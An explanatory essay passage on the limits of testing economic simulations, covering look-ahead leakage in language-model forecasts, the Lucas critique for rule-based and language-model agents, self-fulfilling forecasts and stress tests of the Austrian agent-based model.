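Look-ahead leakage makes it hard to test whether simulations built on language models can forecast an economy. Economists usually test a forecasting method by going back to a date such as January 2008, using only the data from before it, and comparing the forecast with what followed. But a 2025 language model was trained on thousands of accounts of the financial crisis, so nobody can tell whether its forecast of a recession comes from the data in the prompt or from its training data.

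Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found in *The Memorization Problem* (2025) that language models could recall exact values of major economic indicators from before their training cutoff. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not stop it from using what it remembered. Hiding company names also gave little protection, because the models could often identify the company from small clues in the text. Good results on historical data are therefore weak evidence that a language model can forecast.

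Testing a model only on events after its training data end prevents it from recalling the outcomes. A sharp drop in accuracy at that date suggests that the earlier results came from memory. But new economic outcomes arrive slowly. If a model comes closer to the true figure than its rival in 60 per cent of quarters, it takes about 100 quarters, or 25 years, for that record to be two standard errors better than chance. Companies replace their models every few months. Testing many countries at once adds less evidence than the same number of independent tests would, because their recessions tend to coincide.

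A second remedy is to train models only on text from before a given date. He, Lv and colleagues did this in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) with a series of models, each with a later cut-off. The models predicted the next day's share returns from news about as well as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that leakage had added little to the ordinary model's results. This is weaker evidence about recessions, because people write about them for decades, while few write about a particular day's returns afterwards. Date-limited models are also small and trained on less text, and smaller models have generally been worse at imitating people.

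The builders of a rule-based model know how past crises turned out, and that knowledge can affect a test of the model. This happens when Jaraiz excludes the years of the euro crisis, or when a modeller adds a housing market because the 2008 crisis began there. The leak is smaller than the one through a foundation model's training data, and it is easier to see because readers can inspect every rule and every excluded year. Publishing a forecast in advance prevents both leaks.

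### The Lucas critique

Even if a model passes every test on past data, a rule fitted under one policy may not hold under another, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976.

The autoregressions in the Austrian model show how this happens. The one for quarterly inflation in the euro area, estimated up to the end of 2010, is

$$\pi(t) = 0.0026 + 0.3834\,\pi(t-1)$$

Suppose agents forecast inflation with a rule that settles at 0.42 per cent a quarter, or about 1.7 per cent a year, and the central bank announces that it will now aim for 4 per cent a year. The agents go on expecting 1.7 per cent because the rule doesn't respond to announcements. Even after a quarter in which prices rise at the new rate, they expect an annual rate of only 2.6 per cent for the next quarter. Real firms and unions would have read the news and might have raised their prices and wage claims at once. Agents who re-estimate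 their rule eventually catch up, but a central bank most wants to know how people will react in the first year.

Production has the same weakness. A firm in the Austrian model must use materials in the fixed proportions recorded in the input–output table. If gas becomes very expensive, the simulated firm can't switch to a substitute as a real firm would try to, so the model will tend to exaggerate the damage.

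A rule-based model can produce implausible results without any warning. To test their BeforeIT software, Meligrana and colleagues had a computer adjust 17 settings, including tax rates and household habits, to make Austria's simulated GDP grow as fast as possible. It found settings that raised GDP by about 122 per cent in one quarter. They did not present this as policy advice, but a user who searches such a model for the best tax rates needs some way to tell when the answer is outside the range in which the rules make sense.

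Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona explain that economists who assume maximising agents can answer the Lucas critique because their agents work out a new best response in every new setting. But this assumes that people reason much better than they do. Agents run by a language model appear to avoid this problem, since they can read a policy announcement and reconsider without being perfectly rational.

Language-model agents partly escape the Lucas critique, which warns that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because they can respond to a policy that no rule anticipated. But they may not respond as people would. What they learn about reactions to a higher inflation target comes from text about earlier policies, much of it by economists, so they may behave like readers of the financial press, while most households barely notice the central bank. When tested on experiments,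 language models have also often exaggerated the effect of a change. Further training on records of human choices would bring back the problem the critique describes, because people made those choices under the old policy. Randomised trials of different conditions are the best protection, but nobody can randomise a country's inflation target.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A third limit, which applies even to a perfect model, is that trading on a forecast changes the price it predicts. Suppose a share costs $100 and a trusted simulation shows that it will be worth $110 in a month. Traders buy immediately, and the price rises towards $110 today instead of next month. Such a forecast is profitable only while few people act on it. Even a single large investor can use up the gain, because its own orders move the price. In the earlier example of the square-root law, buying 4 per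 cent of a day's volume raises the price by 20 cents, so if the expected gain was 20 cents, the last shares bought bring no profit.

In the wider economy, a forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. If a central bank's forecast of weak growth persuades firms to put off investment, growth will be weaker. Suppose that actual growth $y$ depends on the published forecast $f$ like this:

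$$y = 1.4 + 0.3f$$

If a forecaster publishes a growth forecast of 1 per cent, growth will be 1.7 per cent. If the published forecast is 2 per cent, growth will also be 2 per cent, so a correct public forecast exists. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a forecast is possible under fairly general conditions.

A simulation can look for a forecast that stays correct after publication by telling its agents the forecast, then repeating the run with each new result. In the example, where the outcome is 1.4 plus 0.3 times the published forecast, a forecast of 1.0 gives 1.7, a forecast of 1.7 gives 1.91, the third run gives 1.97, and the sequence approaches 2. This works only if the agents react to forecasts as strongly as people do. The 0.3, which represents that reaction, is as important as the 1.4 and harder to measure. The method doesn't help a trader,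 because a share price forecast that stays correct after publication leaves no profit to be made from it.

Simulators could strengthen this feedback. If many banks bought forecasts from the same supplier, they would tend to sell the same assets on the same day, and the supplier's records of past behaviour would contain no example of such simultaneous selling.

### Conditional questions and stress tests

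These limits help explain why institutions mostly use simulated economies for "what if" questions. Meligrana and colleagues list studies of the pandemic, the inflation of 2021 to 2023, migration, floods, and work lost to heat, all based on the Austrian model or its relatives. The Bank of Canada has used its own version to analyze monetary policy. Poledna and colleagues used theirs to estimate that Austria could take several years to recover from its lockdowns.

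A simulation can estimate the effect of a change by running the economy with and without it. In one of BeforeIT's examples, households spend a 2 per cent larger share of their income for four quarters, and the program compares GDP with that of an otherwise identical economy, averaged over 64 runs. Some errors cancel in this comparison. If growth is a percentage point too high in both versions, the difference between them can still be right. A model that forecasts no better than an autoregression may therefore still be useful for estimating such effects, which an autoregression for GDP alone can't do.

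A stress test applies the same idea to a severe shock. A supervisor specifies a scenario, such as a 30 per cent fall in house prices and a doubling of unemployment, and checks which banks run out of capital. Agent-based models are well suited to this because they can represent one bank's losses spreading to others, as with the bankruptcies in the Austrian model. The supervisor needs a believable account of what would follow from the scenario, but not the probability that it will happen.

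Scoring a simulated scenario is much harder than scoring a forecast, because most scenarios never happen. When one does, the details differ, as when a modeller assumes one lockdown and the government later orders three. Nobody observes the economy without the shock, so there is no measurement to compare with the difference between simulated runs with and without it. If a stress test persuades banks to hold more capital and none of them fails, the warning could have worked or could have been wrong.

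Replaying a past shock can partly test a simulated economy. When Jaraiz imposed a pandemic on his small simulation of the Austrian economy, GDP fell by 4.6 per cent in the first year, compared with 6.6 per cent in reality. The test is only partial because the modeller already knows what happened when deciding how hard the simulated lockdown hits each industry.

Another check is to give the model the true path of some variables and score it on the others. Poledna and colleagues did this with exports, imports and government spending. By Jaraiz's calculation, this version missed Austria's annual growth by an average of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for the IMF. The comparison favors the model, since exports equal about half of Austria's GDP and the IMF had to forecast them. Supplying the true paths is still a sound way to test the model's rules, because it shows how the simulated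 economy behaves under the right conditions, whether or not anyone could have predicted them.
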